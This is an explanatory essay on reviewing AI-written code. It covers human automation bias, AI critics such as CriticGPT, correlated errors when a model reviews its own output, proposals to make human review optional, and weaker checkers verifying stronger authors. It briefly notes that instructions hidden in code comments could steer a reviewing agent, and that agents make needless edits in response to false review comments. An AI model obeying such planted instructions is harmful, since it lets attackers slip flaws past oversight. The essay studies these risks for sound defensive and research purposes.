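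*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two smaller experiments that did find effects. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when these were labelled as machine-written. In the other, which had 28 participants, those who knew that an AI had written the code put more effort into certain kinds of checking and performed better on some measures.

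Labeling code as human-written or AI-written can change a reviewer's attitude, but it doesn't change how visible the flaws are. To measure visibility, researchers would have to give the same reviewers real flaws that people and agents made on the same tasks, then compare what share of each the reviewers catch. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that reviewers face more flaws in AI-written code, and that some may also be harder to see.

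Flaws in AI-written code may be harder for reviewers to find than flaws in human-written code. Agents usually run the tests and fix whatever fails before a person looks at the code, so the flaws that reach the reviewer are mostly ones the tests don't catch. Careful human authors do this too, but agents can do it every time. If agents' changes are also more complex than people's, the result from Singh and colleagues suggests that the complexity alone will lead reviewers to accept more of the agents' mistakes.

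### Why people approve flawed code

#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in aviation and monitoring found that it leads people to overlook problems the system fails to flag and to act on its bad advice. The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

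Code reviewers can trust two automated systems, the agent and the checks. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* ran the tests and the required checks and, when both passed, assumed that the solution was correct, despite a warning that the checks covered only the basics. Since labels made no clear difference in the largest experiment, people may be trusting the passing checks more than the AI. If so, the same checks would also mislead them about a colleague's code.

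Some of this trust is reasonable. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users before the experiment, and one described examining a system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. Suppose one change in 50 contains a silent defect, and a thorough check takes five minutes longer than a quick one. Even if thorough checks never failed, the reviewer would spend over four extra hours for each defect found. That time is worth spending on a payment system but probably not on a prototype. But the reviewer has to decide how closely to look before knowing whether a change has a defect.

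#### Code that looks competent

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that faulty AI code looks more trustworthy than it is because it is fluent. People make mistakes for reasons such as slips, wrong assumptions or overload, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot them. A language model produces code by choosing likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look right.

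This is plausible, but the account of how agents work is incomplete, because current agents also run and revise their code. People's mistakes often look right too, at least to other people. Kaufman and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence for the effect of fluency. Adding a written explanation to an assertion did not improve people's judgement overall. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, yet poor explanations raised their average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

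The researchers also watched ten developers think aloud, and found that they often compared an assertion with the documentation one clause at a time. This helps explain how developers can accept an assertion that mentions all the right things but combines them wrongly.

#### The missing test of understanding

Spinellis argues that a programmer has to understand unfamiliar code before making a substantial change to it, because otherwise the change probably won't work. Reviewing doesn't test understanding in this way, because someone can see that an agent's change passes the checks, feel that it makes sense and approve it without understanding it.

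The reviewer therefore has to judge their own understanding as well as the code, and people are often bad at this. Spinellis cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. It was found in experiments in which students tried to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Spinellis also expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, since they lack the knowledge they would need to notice the gaps in their understanding.

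With human-written code, the author had to pass this test, even though reviewers never did. The reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to look at it, as Osmani noted, so a quick approval can mean that nobody has understood it.

Spinellis presents no new data, but the experiments fit the argument reasonably well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident. One participant understood the expected output but only part of the code, and accepted the code after running the tests. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading and thinking, which is roughly what an author would have had to do before writing the code.

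### What people say they do

Surveys are more reassuring than experiments. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 89.8% said they regularly verify AI-generated code before using it. Manual review was the most common method, at 78.1%.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* went beyond the required checks in 65 of 71 attempts (92%) but still missed most of the silent defects. Most of them could have said truthfully that they verify AI-written code. Some people probably do exaggerate how much they verify, especially in a survey of volunteers. But even if everyone answers truthfully, a survey that asks only whether people verify will show high rates where verification achieves little.

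Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for the AI-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55.2% treated their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. Respondents could see what the researchers were comparing, which may have widened the gap. But some observed behaviour is consistent with their answers, including the extra rounds of review that Zhong and colleagues found for AI-generated code.

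Relying on reasoning through critical cases is sensible, since a person who thinks of the refund will find the billing defect. But participants in the experiment failed at this step more often than at any other. In 29 of the 71 attempts, they never tested a risk specific to the task. Some asked the agent to deal with edge cases or write the tests, without necessarily knowing which cases it had left out.

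Of the practitioners, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they had unresolved doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written change. Blocking on doubt stops a flawed change only if the reviewer has doubts, and most participants who missed a silent defect had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

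## Can AI reviewers make up for what people miss?

AI reviewers catch some of the flaws that people miss, including bugs that later caused incidents at Anthropic. They also miss many, and in one experiment current models could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. An AI reviewer adds less if it overlooks the same flaws as the human reviewer or the AI that wrote the code. Researchers have only begun to measure this overlap.

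### A critic trained on planted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI built a model called CriticGPT to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used the ratings to train ChatGPT, so a contractor who overlooked a bug was rewarding ChatGPT for writing it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. They needed code with known flaws, so contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if they had caught it in review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict how people would rate a critique, and trained the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly.

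Contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. The natural errors are closer to real use, but a human rater had already spotted each of them, so that test mostly left out errors that people overlook.

The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the critics did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they often didn't know the software libraries involved. Better reviewers would probably have narrowed the gap.

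CriticGPT's main weakness was that it invented bugs and nitpicked far more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one.

People working with CriticGPT did better on this count. The contractors received its critique as a draft to edit, and they often deleted comments but less often added any. Their edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and contained fewer invented ones, though still more than critiques people wrote without AI. In these teams the AI found most of the flaws and the person removed false alarms. That only works if the person can tell an invented bug from a real one, which took Trębacz an hour in the case described earlier.

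CriticGPT could also point people to errors they had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques did so for only 6% of the answers called flawless. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. For about three in four of those flagged answers, the rating did not drop substantially.

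### Fewer comments, but better ones

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code. The reviewer that OpenAI described in December 2025 can open any file in a codebase and run the code. In the online shop, for example, a diff might change how customers cancel orders while the refund rule is in a file the diff doesn't show. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open other files and run the code than when it had only the diff. Training GPT-5 for review improved the results further.

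They also chose to miss some flaws in return for higher precision, meaning the share of comments that are correct. Their reasoning was that developers will ignore or switch off a noisy reviewer, however many bugs it finds. Their formula for the value of a comment, which the first section introduced, can be rearranged to show how likely a comment must be to be correct before it is worth making:

P(correct) > (cost of verification + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

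Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The AI reviewer then saves time overall only if more than 15/70, or about 21%, of its comments are correct.

The threshold depends heavily on how serious the flaw is. If the flaw would take ten hours to repair later, a comment is worth making even if it has only a 2.5% chance of being right. If it is a spelling mistake that would take two minutes to deal with later, even a comment that is certain to be right wastes time, because checking it takes five. But if a reviewer posted every comment that had a 2.5% chance of being right, 39 out of 40 of them would be wrong, and developers would soon stop reading them. The threshold therefore also has to account for how much false alarms reduce developers' trust in later comments.

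A reviewer designed this way will sometimes detect a possible flaw and not report it, so a lack of comments doesn't mean the change is sound.

The AI reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote entirely by itself. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code. That is plausible, but people who hand a whole task to an agent may respond to comments differently from people who wrote the code themselves.

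A code change made in response to a review comment doesn't prove that the comment was right. In an experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models received GitHub Copilot's review comments on pull requests that had no defects. Each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. People working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, but an agent may change the code in response to a false alarm.

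However, in OpenAI's other measurement, which used known issues from its own codebase, the reviewer caught a smaller share of the issues in Codex's code than in people's code. The gap persisted at every level of computing effort the researchers tried, and as they reduced the effort, performance fell faster on Codex's code than on people's code.

### Flaws that nobody has found

An earlier AI reviewer had found the known issues in that test, and people had confirmed them. As Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, such a test can't show whether new findings are valid without further human work. It also gives no information about flaws that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed.

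Suppose a codebase contains 100 serious flaws and earlier reviews found 50 of them. A new reviewer that finds 40 of those 50 scores 80% on the test. Its true catch rate could be anywhere from 40%, if it finds none of the other 50 flaws, to 90%, if it finds them all. The true rate is probably below 80%, since the flaws earlier reviews found were presumably the easier ones. But a reviewer with different strengths could do better on the flaws that others missed, and the test wouldn't measure that.

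Planting flaws avoids the problem, although planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Another method is to study bugs that no one caught before they did visible harm. Anthropic did this retrospectively for its chatbot site, claude.ai. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

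This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can make up for what people miss, because Anthropic's engineers and existing checks had let all of these bugs through. Catching a third of such difficult bugs is a lot, though the other two thirds would still have reached users. The essay doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of false alarms the same review would have raised on harmless changes, and its analysis leaves out bugs that never caused a noticeable incident. The warnings would also have helped only if someone had read and acted on them.

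### What current reviewers achieve

Anthropic began selling its internal review system to other companies in March 2026. Several agents look for bugs in a pull request at the same time, then check one another's findings to remove false alarms. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. The system reported at least one issue in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25.

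In one case the system flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it.

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure is better read as a minimum for the false-alarm rate, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. If the true rate is close to 1%, AI reviewers have improved greatly since CriticGPT.

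The team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has gone further by having an AI classifier decide whether zero, one or two people must approve a change (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

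If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the team reversed about 1.2 times as many changes as before (2 × 0.6), which is a good result for twice the output. How much the AI reviewers contributed is hard to tell, since the process also includes tests, gradual releases and a separate security review, and Claude itself may have started writing better code. The reversal figures also include only mistakes that someone noticed, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a good result because it sells the reviewer.

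In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) got much less encouraging results when they asked models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished code was correct. The code was written for requests drawn from real open-source projects, and the models' answers were checked against hidden tests based on ones the projects' developers had written. The models were right 53% of the time. The lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

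These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The agents in the experiment submitted code only when they believed it was finished, usually after it had passed their own tests, so they had probably already fixed the obvious mistakes. Anthropic's system also uses several agents and spends much longer on each change. More importantly, the two companies' figures measure how well reviewers find real bugs, while the experiment measures how well they judge whether code is correct. A reviewer that finds three bugs and misses a fourth is useful, but it would be wrong to call the code correct once those three were fixed. AI reviewers seem good enough at finding bugs to justify their cost, but their approval is not yet strong evidence that code is correct.

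More elaborate instructions may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that asking a model to explain its verdict and propose fixes can lead it to flag correct code as wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Logic bugs make software break unstated rules it should follow, often without any visible failure.

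### When the author reviews its own work

In the gym experiment, the agent treated a refund like a cancelled charge and ignored it. If the reviewing model makes the same assumption, it will find that the code matches its mistaken idea of what the code should do, and five copies of that model may all agree that the code is correct.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) states the general problem. A second reviewer greatly reduces the number of missed flaws only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the flaws, the share that both miss is

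m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers that always miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses half. Two independent reviewers would both miss 25%, and two identical ones would both miss 50%, so the second would add nothing. At a correlation of 0.6, both would miss 40%.

The paper argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are far from independent, because they share an architecture, training data and training objectives. That is a good reason to expect some correlation, but only experiments can show how much.

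Companies often use such pairs. OpenAI's author and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, as Trębacz and colleagues note. In the GitHub records behind *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), Copilot reviewed 166,442 pull requests that Copilot had also written, and 21,022 from other AI products. It left an average of 2.35 comments on Copilot's pull requests and 1.49 on the others. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own product's work, while Codex showed almost no difference. AI reviewers therefore don't seem to be more lenient toward their own product's code. But comment counts don't measure how many flaws both the author and the reviewer missed.

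#### Recognising one's own vulnerabilities

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested self-review more directly. They asked five models to write code for security-sensitive tasks, then used Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, to prove that some of the code was vulnerable. For each proven vulnerability, Z3 produced an input that would trigger it.

Many of the flaws involved numbers that grow too large. A program might need memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each, and multiply *n* by four to get the size. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³². If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the product should be 2³² + 4, but the computer gets 4. The program then reserves room for one number and tries to store more than a billion, overwriting the memory next to the reserved space.

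The researchers gave each model its own vulnerable code and asked it to review the code for security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 cases (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18.

An AI reviewer can still be useful when it is the same model as the author, since a model can evidently spot many of its own mistakes when asked to look for them. Both had the same knowledge, but only the reviewer had instructions to think about security.

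Still, we can infer little about ordinary review from the 79% figure. All 89 pieces of code were vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, which could partly explain Mistral's perfect score. The request named the kind of flaw to look for, and such overflows are well known. No other model reviewed the same code, so we can't tell whether an independent reviewer would have done better. The models are also old now, and they wrote the code in one attempt, without the checking current agents usually do before submitting their work. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analysis tool they used, though the overflow example is easy to verify by hand.

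#### Does a different model help?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of AI reviewers on the same 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by that same model, in fresh sessions, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised the share to 56.7%.

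Using a different model as the reviewer appears to help, but the advantage may come from the reviewer's ability as well as its independence. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model working alone scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests even more strongly that ability matters. Its experiment used programming-contest problems and counted how many wrong programs each reviewer fixed and how many correct ones it broke:

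| Author | Reviewer | Fixed | Broke | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | −10 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Codex's review made Claude's programs worse overall, even though the two are different models. Claude's programs may have been mostly correct already, which would have given Codex more chances to break a program than to fix one.

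In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who writes as paddo criticised Anthropic's process because every AI reviewer in it is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes or versions of changes after Claude had reviewed them, and found at least one serious bug in 29. In one case, two models independently found that the code would count a refund twice if the payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

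These figures are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some of those bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also decided which findings were real. The logs include no second review by Claude for comparison, and such a review might have found some of the same bugs.

Buying a reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. Song cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models. If that holds for code review, better models will leave fewer flaws, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

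The experiments compare AI reviewers with one another. To know what human review still adds, researchers would also have to measure how often people catch the flaws that AI reviewers miss.

### Should human review be optional?

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, thinks agents have already made mandatory human review obsolete for most changes. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus goes through the traditional goals of review and argues that agents can meet each of them faster and more cheaply:

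| Goal | Monperrus's argument | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Agents can follow data through a whole program and never tire | Much of the evidence concerns agents that write fixes, which is a different task from review |
| Consistent style | Automatic formatters do much of this already, and agents can handle naming and idiom too | Few |
| Security | Agents can search systematically for known kinds of weakness | The reviewer may share the author's blind spots |
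| Spreading knowledge | Agents can explain each change and keep documentation current | Colleagues may not read it |
| Team awareness | Monperrus lists this goal but gives no separate argument for it | People who review nothing may lose track of what others are doing |

The second part of the case is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Monperrus argues that human reviewers can't find the subtle errors in plausible AI code, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. On this view, human review delays the work and creates false confidence. The experiments in the previous section partly support this, since people missed half or more of the flaws. Anthropic also says customers have told it that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely, although Chen and Stratton found that reviews grew longer and drew more comments after firms adopted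 agents. But a reviewer who catches even 40% of flaws prevents a lot of damage.

Monperrus then argues that human review becomes less worthwhile as agents improve, because fewer flaws remain for people to catch while an hour of a person's time costs as much as before. At some point review is no longer worth its cost, and Monperrus believes that most routine changes have passed that point.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how many of the flaws missed by agents people would catch, and nobody seems to have measured that. Suppose agents catch 60 of every 100 flaws. If people would catch 20 of the remaining 40, dropping human review doubles the number of flaws that get through, from 20 to 40. If people would catch only two, the number barely rises, from 38 to 40. A longer version of *The End of Code Review* calls for a benchmark comparing agents with human reviewers on known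 defects, and concedes that without one, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence. The claim that human review is no longer worth the effort therefore rests on indirect evidence too.

Monperrus would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code that a named person must be legally responsible for. They would also review changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, and any change the agents report being unsure about. With these exceptions, the proposal looks a lot like what the Claude Code team already does. According to paddo, that team always requires a human reviewer for changes to billing and the update installer, and never counts an agent's approval as a person's.

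#### Shared errors

Monperrus accepts that an author and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. These agents could be based on different models, with specialised models for security. Song's results suggest that this would help but still leave many flaws, since even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors. Requiring more agents to approve would catch more flaws, but it would also block more sound changes, because one agent's false alarm would be enough to block a change.

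An attacker could deliberately cause shared errors by hiding instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment. Monperrus calls this a new kind of risk that human reviewers don't face, and says no defence fully solves it.

#### Accountability

If an approved change harms someone, people will want to know who was responsible. Monperrus replies that companies already let automated tests and security scanners block or release software without naming a person responsible for each decision. Agents can also leave a fuller record of what they checked than a colleague who writes a few comments. On this view, companies should address privacy and fairness when they plan a product and when they monitor it after release.

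An agent's approval is only partly comparable to a test, because a person decided what the test should check and anyone can rerun it and get the same answer, while the approval is a judgement that may differ next time. A company could still make a manager answerable for the whole system, as it does with other machinery. But a manager who has never seen a change can answer for it only in a formal sense. The longer version of Monperrus's paper says that liability for harmful approvals needs sustained attention from lawyers and engineers.

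#### Over-reliance

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams might treat a clean AI review as a guarantee, and say the AI reviewer should support careful judgement, not replace it. They report that fewer merged changes have needed later bug fixes, which suggests that over-reliance hasn't yet cancelled out the benefit at OpenAI.

Under Monperrus's proposal, people would rely more on AI reviewers, because a person would look at a routine change only if an agent reported doubt or the change crossed a risk threshold. This works if agents report doubt when they might be wrong. Monperrus therefore wants developers to train reviewers to say "I don't know" and to give confidence estimates that match their accuracy. Until reviewers do this, the flaws most likely to reach users are those in changes that look routine and that the AI approves with confidence. The one-line authentication change at Anthropic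 looked routine, and the AI caught the problem. If the AI had missed it, a rule that sends people only doubtful cases would not have sent them that change.

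## When can a weaker reviewer check a stronger author?

A weaker reviewer can check a stronger author when an independent check settles the question, such as running the code on a case whose right answer the reviewer knows. Without one, the reviewer can only set their own judgement against the author's, which is probably better. Machine-checked proof is the most rigorous form of independent check, and AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. But a proof only shows that code meets its specification, the statement of what the software must do, and someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

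### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 work, no matter how clever the proposer was. Computer scientists have applied this idea to software since the 1990s. In "proof-carrying code", which *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* cites as a precedent, a program from an untrusted source comes with a certificate that the recipient's computer can check.

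With ordinary code, the reviewer has this advantage mainly when the code is wrong. If the online shop's new code refunds $40 for a $50 order that the customer cancelled in time, that one case proves the code is flawed, even to someone who can't read it. A single correct refund doesn't prove the code is right, because it has to work for every possible order. A weak reviewer can therefore have good reason to reject a change long before having good reason to approve one.

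The advantage shrinks when nobody knows which case to try. In the gym experiment, most of the difficulty in getting that function right was thinking of back-to-back classes. The advantage disappears if the reviewer doesn't know the correct result, because they can't judge the output of even the right test case.

Producing work can even become easier than checking it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models found over 29,000 candidate security flaws in important software projects in six months. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, and Anthropic describes human capacity to validate the findings as the bottleneck.

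### Flaws that don't show in the diff

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo and colleagues studied what a weak reviewer needs in order to judge a stronger agent's work. They had GPT-5.4 attempt 154 tasks from ten open-source Python projects, then ran each project's official tests, which the agent couldn't see. Of the resulting patches (proposed changes to existing code), 101 failed. Users of GPT-5.4 would probably have seen a much lower failure rate, since the study's agent had only twelve turns per task and very simple tools.

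Of the 101 defective patches, 76 omitted some required behaviour, nine broke something that had worked before, and 16 changed no code. Omissions are hard for reviewers to spot because every line in the diff can be sensible even when required code is missing.

One task concerned Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django lets programmers search a database for records in which a given field is empty, by passing True, or not empty, by passing False. The task was to make Django reject any other value. GPT-5.4 added a check that raises an error if the value is not in the pair (True, False).

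Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so the guard's check for whether 1 is in the pair returns true, and the search accepts a value it should have refused. A reviewer could read the guard several times without noticing the error, unless they happened to remember this quirk of the language.

GPT-5.4 had also written a test that tries the value 1 and expects an error. The test would have exposed the flaw, but the agent's attempts to run it failed for technical reasons, and the agent finished without running it. A reviewer who saw the new test in the diff could easily have taken it as a sign that the patch worked.

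Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence a reviewer might receive about such a patch. Testimony is whatever the agent wrote, including its summary and the test output in its own record of the work. Structured evidence is material the review system has selected and organised but nobody has checked, such as a list of requirements with notes on possible problems. Grounded evidence comes from a check the review system ran independently of the agent, such as a test or a sound static analysis, which examines code without running it.

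They showed the Django patch to Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, and took five votes each time:

| What the reviewer saw | Relevant content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patch alone | A plausible guard and a new test | Accept, 5–0 |
| Structured evidence | Several warnings, including one that the guard might behave surprisingly with 0 and 1 | Reject, 5–0 |
| Grounded evidence | The official test for this behaviour had failed | Reject, 5–0 |

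The structured evidence led the reviewer to the right verdict here, and one of its warnings pointed to the actual flaw. But the evidence for correct patches included similar warnings, and the same reviewer rejected about 75% of those patches when given evidence of this kind.

### The same reviewers with better evidence

The pattern held for larger reviewers too. When they saw only the patch, reviewers accepted almost everything, so they raised few false alarms and missed most omissions. Structured evidence raised the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together. Guo and colleagues then gave six models the results of the official tests. The figures below cover 122 patches that the researchers had kept aside while designing the experiment, 90 of them defective:

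| Reviewer | Catch rate, structured | False alarms, structured | Catch rate, official tests | False alarms, official tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The numbers in brackets give each model's size in billions of parameters. With structured evidence, no reviewer's rejection rate for defective patches was more than ten percentage points above its rate for sound ones. The models differed mostly in how often they rejected patches of either kind. With the official results, two of the six models classified all 122 patches correctly, and the smallest did better than one nine times its size.

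This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the official tests also determined which patches counted as defective. A reviewer who received the test results already had the answer, and a short script that rejected every patch with a failed test would have scored 100%. The researchers present the experiment as an upper bound for this reason, and recommend applying a decisive test result automatically instead of asking a small model to read it, since the model can misread it. In most of the false alarms they examined from the larger Qwen 2.5 model, it wrote that the official tests had failed while quoting a line showing that they had passed.

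In a second experiment, which comes closer to the difficulty a real reviewer faces, the researchers deleted one branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches. With ordinary structured evidence, Llama caught 7% of these omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. When the evidence named the missing piece, both caught all of them. Weak reviewers can evidently use a correct hint, though a reviewer that believed every hint would have scored just as well. A language model can also suggest what might be missing, but many of its suggestions are wrong, so the reviewer needs a way to tell which ones.

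#### Replacing the official tests

In ordinary work, nobody has hidden tests for a feature an agent has just written. Guo and colleagues therefore built a review system that produced its own checks. It first rejected any patch that changed no code or introduced an error that static analysis could detect. For each remaining patch, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a test based on the task and the patch.

The system ran each new test on the old code before the patched code. It kept the test only if the old code failed because the requested behaviour was missing, since a test the old code already passes can't show that the patch added anything. The online shop's test for a refund after a cancellation would qualify, because the old code has no way to cancel and so fails it. The system then accepted the patch if the patched code passed the test and rejected it otherwise. Patches with no usable test went to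 Llama, which could also return "uncertain".

On the 121 patches that the system scored, the catch rate was 76% and the false-alarm rate was 66%. The system reached a verdict on 89% of the patches and was wrong on about a third of those. Rejecting every patch would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time, because most were defective. Results were similar on 59 patches from a Gemini agent, so the problem was not limited to GPT-5.4.

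Most false alarms came from cases where the system had no decisive check. The automatic steps settled only 36 of the 121 patches. The other 85 went to Llama, which caused 19 of the 21 false alarms.

The generated tests were more useful for rejecting patches than for approving them, as the refund example suggests. Patches that failed a generated test were defective 82% of the time, while those that passed were sound only 30% of the time. Both percentages are rough because they rest on only about 20 patches. About 30% of the patches that changed any code were sound anyway, so passing was almost no evidence that a patch was sound.

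Some tests were too lenient. One checked only one of the required behaviours, so a defective patch passed it. Other tests were stricter than the task required and failed even the project's own correct solution. A person writing the tests could make either mistake, but these results suggest that writing a good test for a vague request is not much easier than fulfilling the request.

All the reviewers in these experiments were models, so the figures don't show how well people would do. A programmer is unlikely to read "passed" as "failed", and might notice that a test covers only part of the task. But people can misjudge grounded evidence too, as some participants in the gym experiment did.

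### Letting a machine check a proof

A test covers only the cases someone tries, and even very simple programs have too many cases to try them all. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 38 million years.

Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that covers every case. Someone writes the specification and a model of how the program runs, both in a precise language. Whoever writes the proof then derives the specification from the model in small steps, and software called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic.

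The checker doesn't need to understand why the author chose those steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model must try again. The checker is small and verified, so it is almost impossible to get an invalid proof past it. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

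Mathematics offers an extreme example of a weak checker and a strong author. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes a computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof runs to 13 million lines, far more than anyone will read. But the theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A reader who understands that sentence can rely on the proof if its formal version is accurate and the proof checker works.

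Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for almost everyone. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The kernel has only about 8,700 lines of code (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

#### What Claude's proofs guarantee

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed how much less work formal verification now takes. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

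The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by "fuzzing", or running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the work, reports that software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input up to a certain size would make the program fail. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

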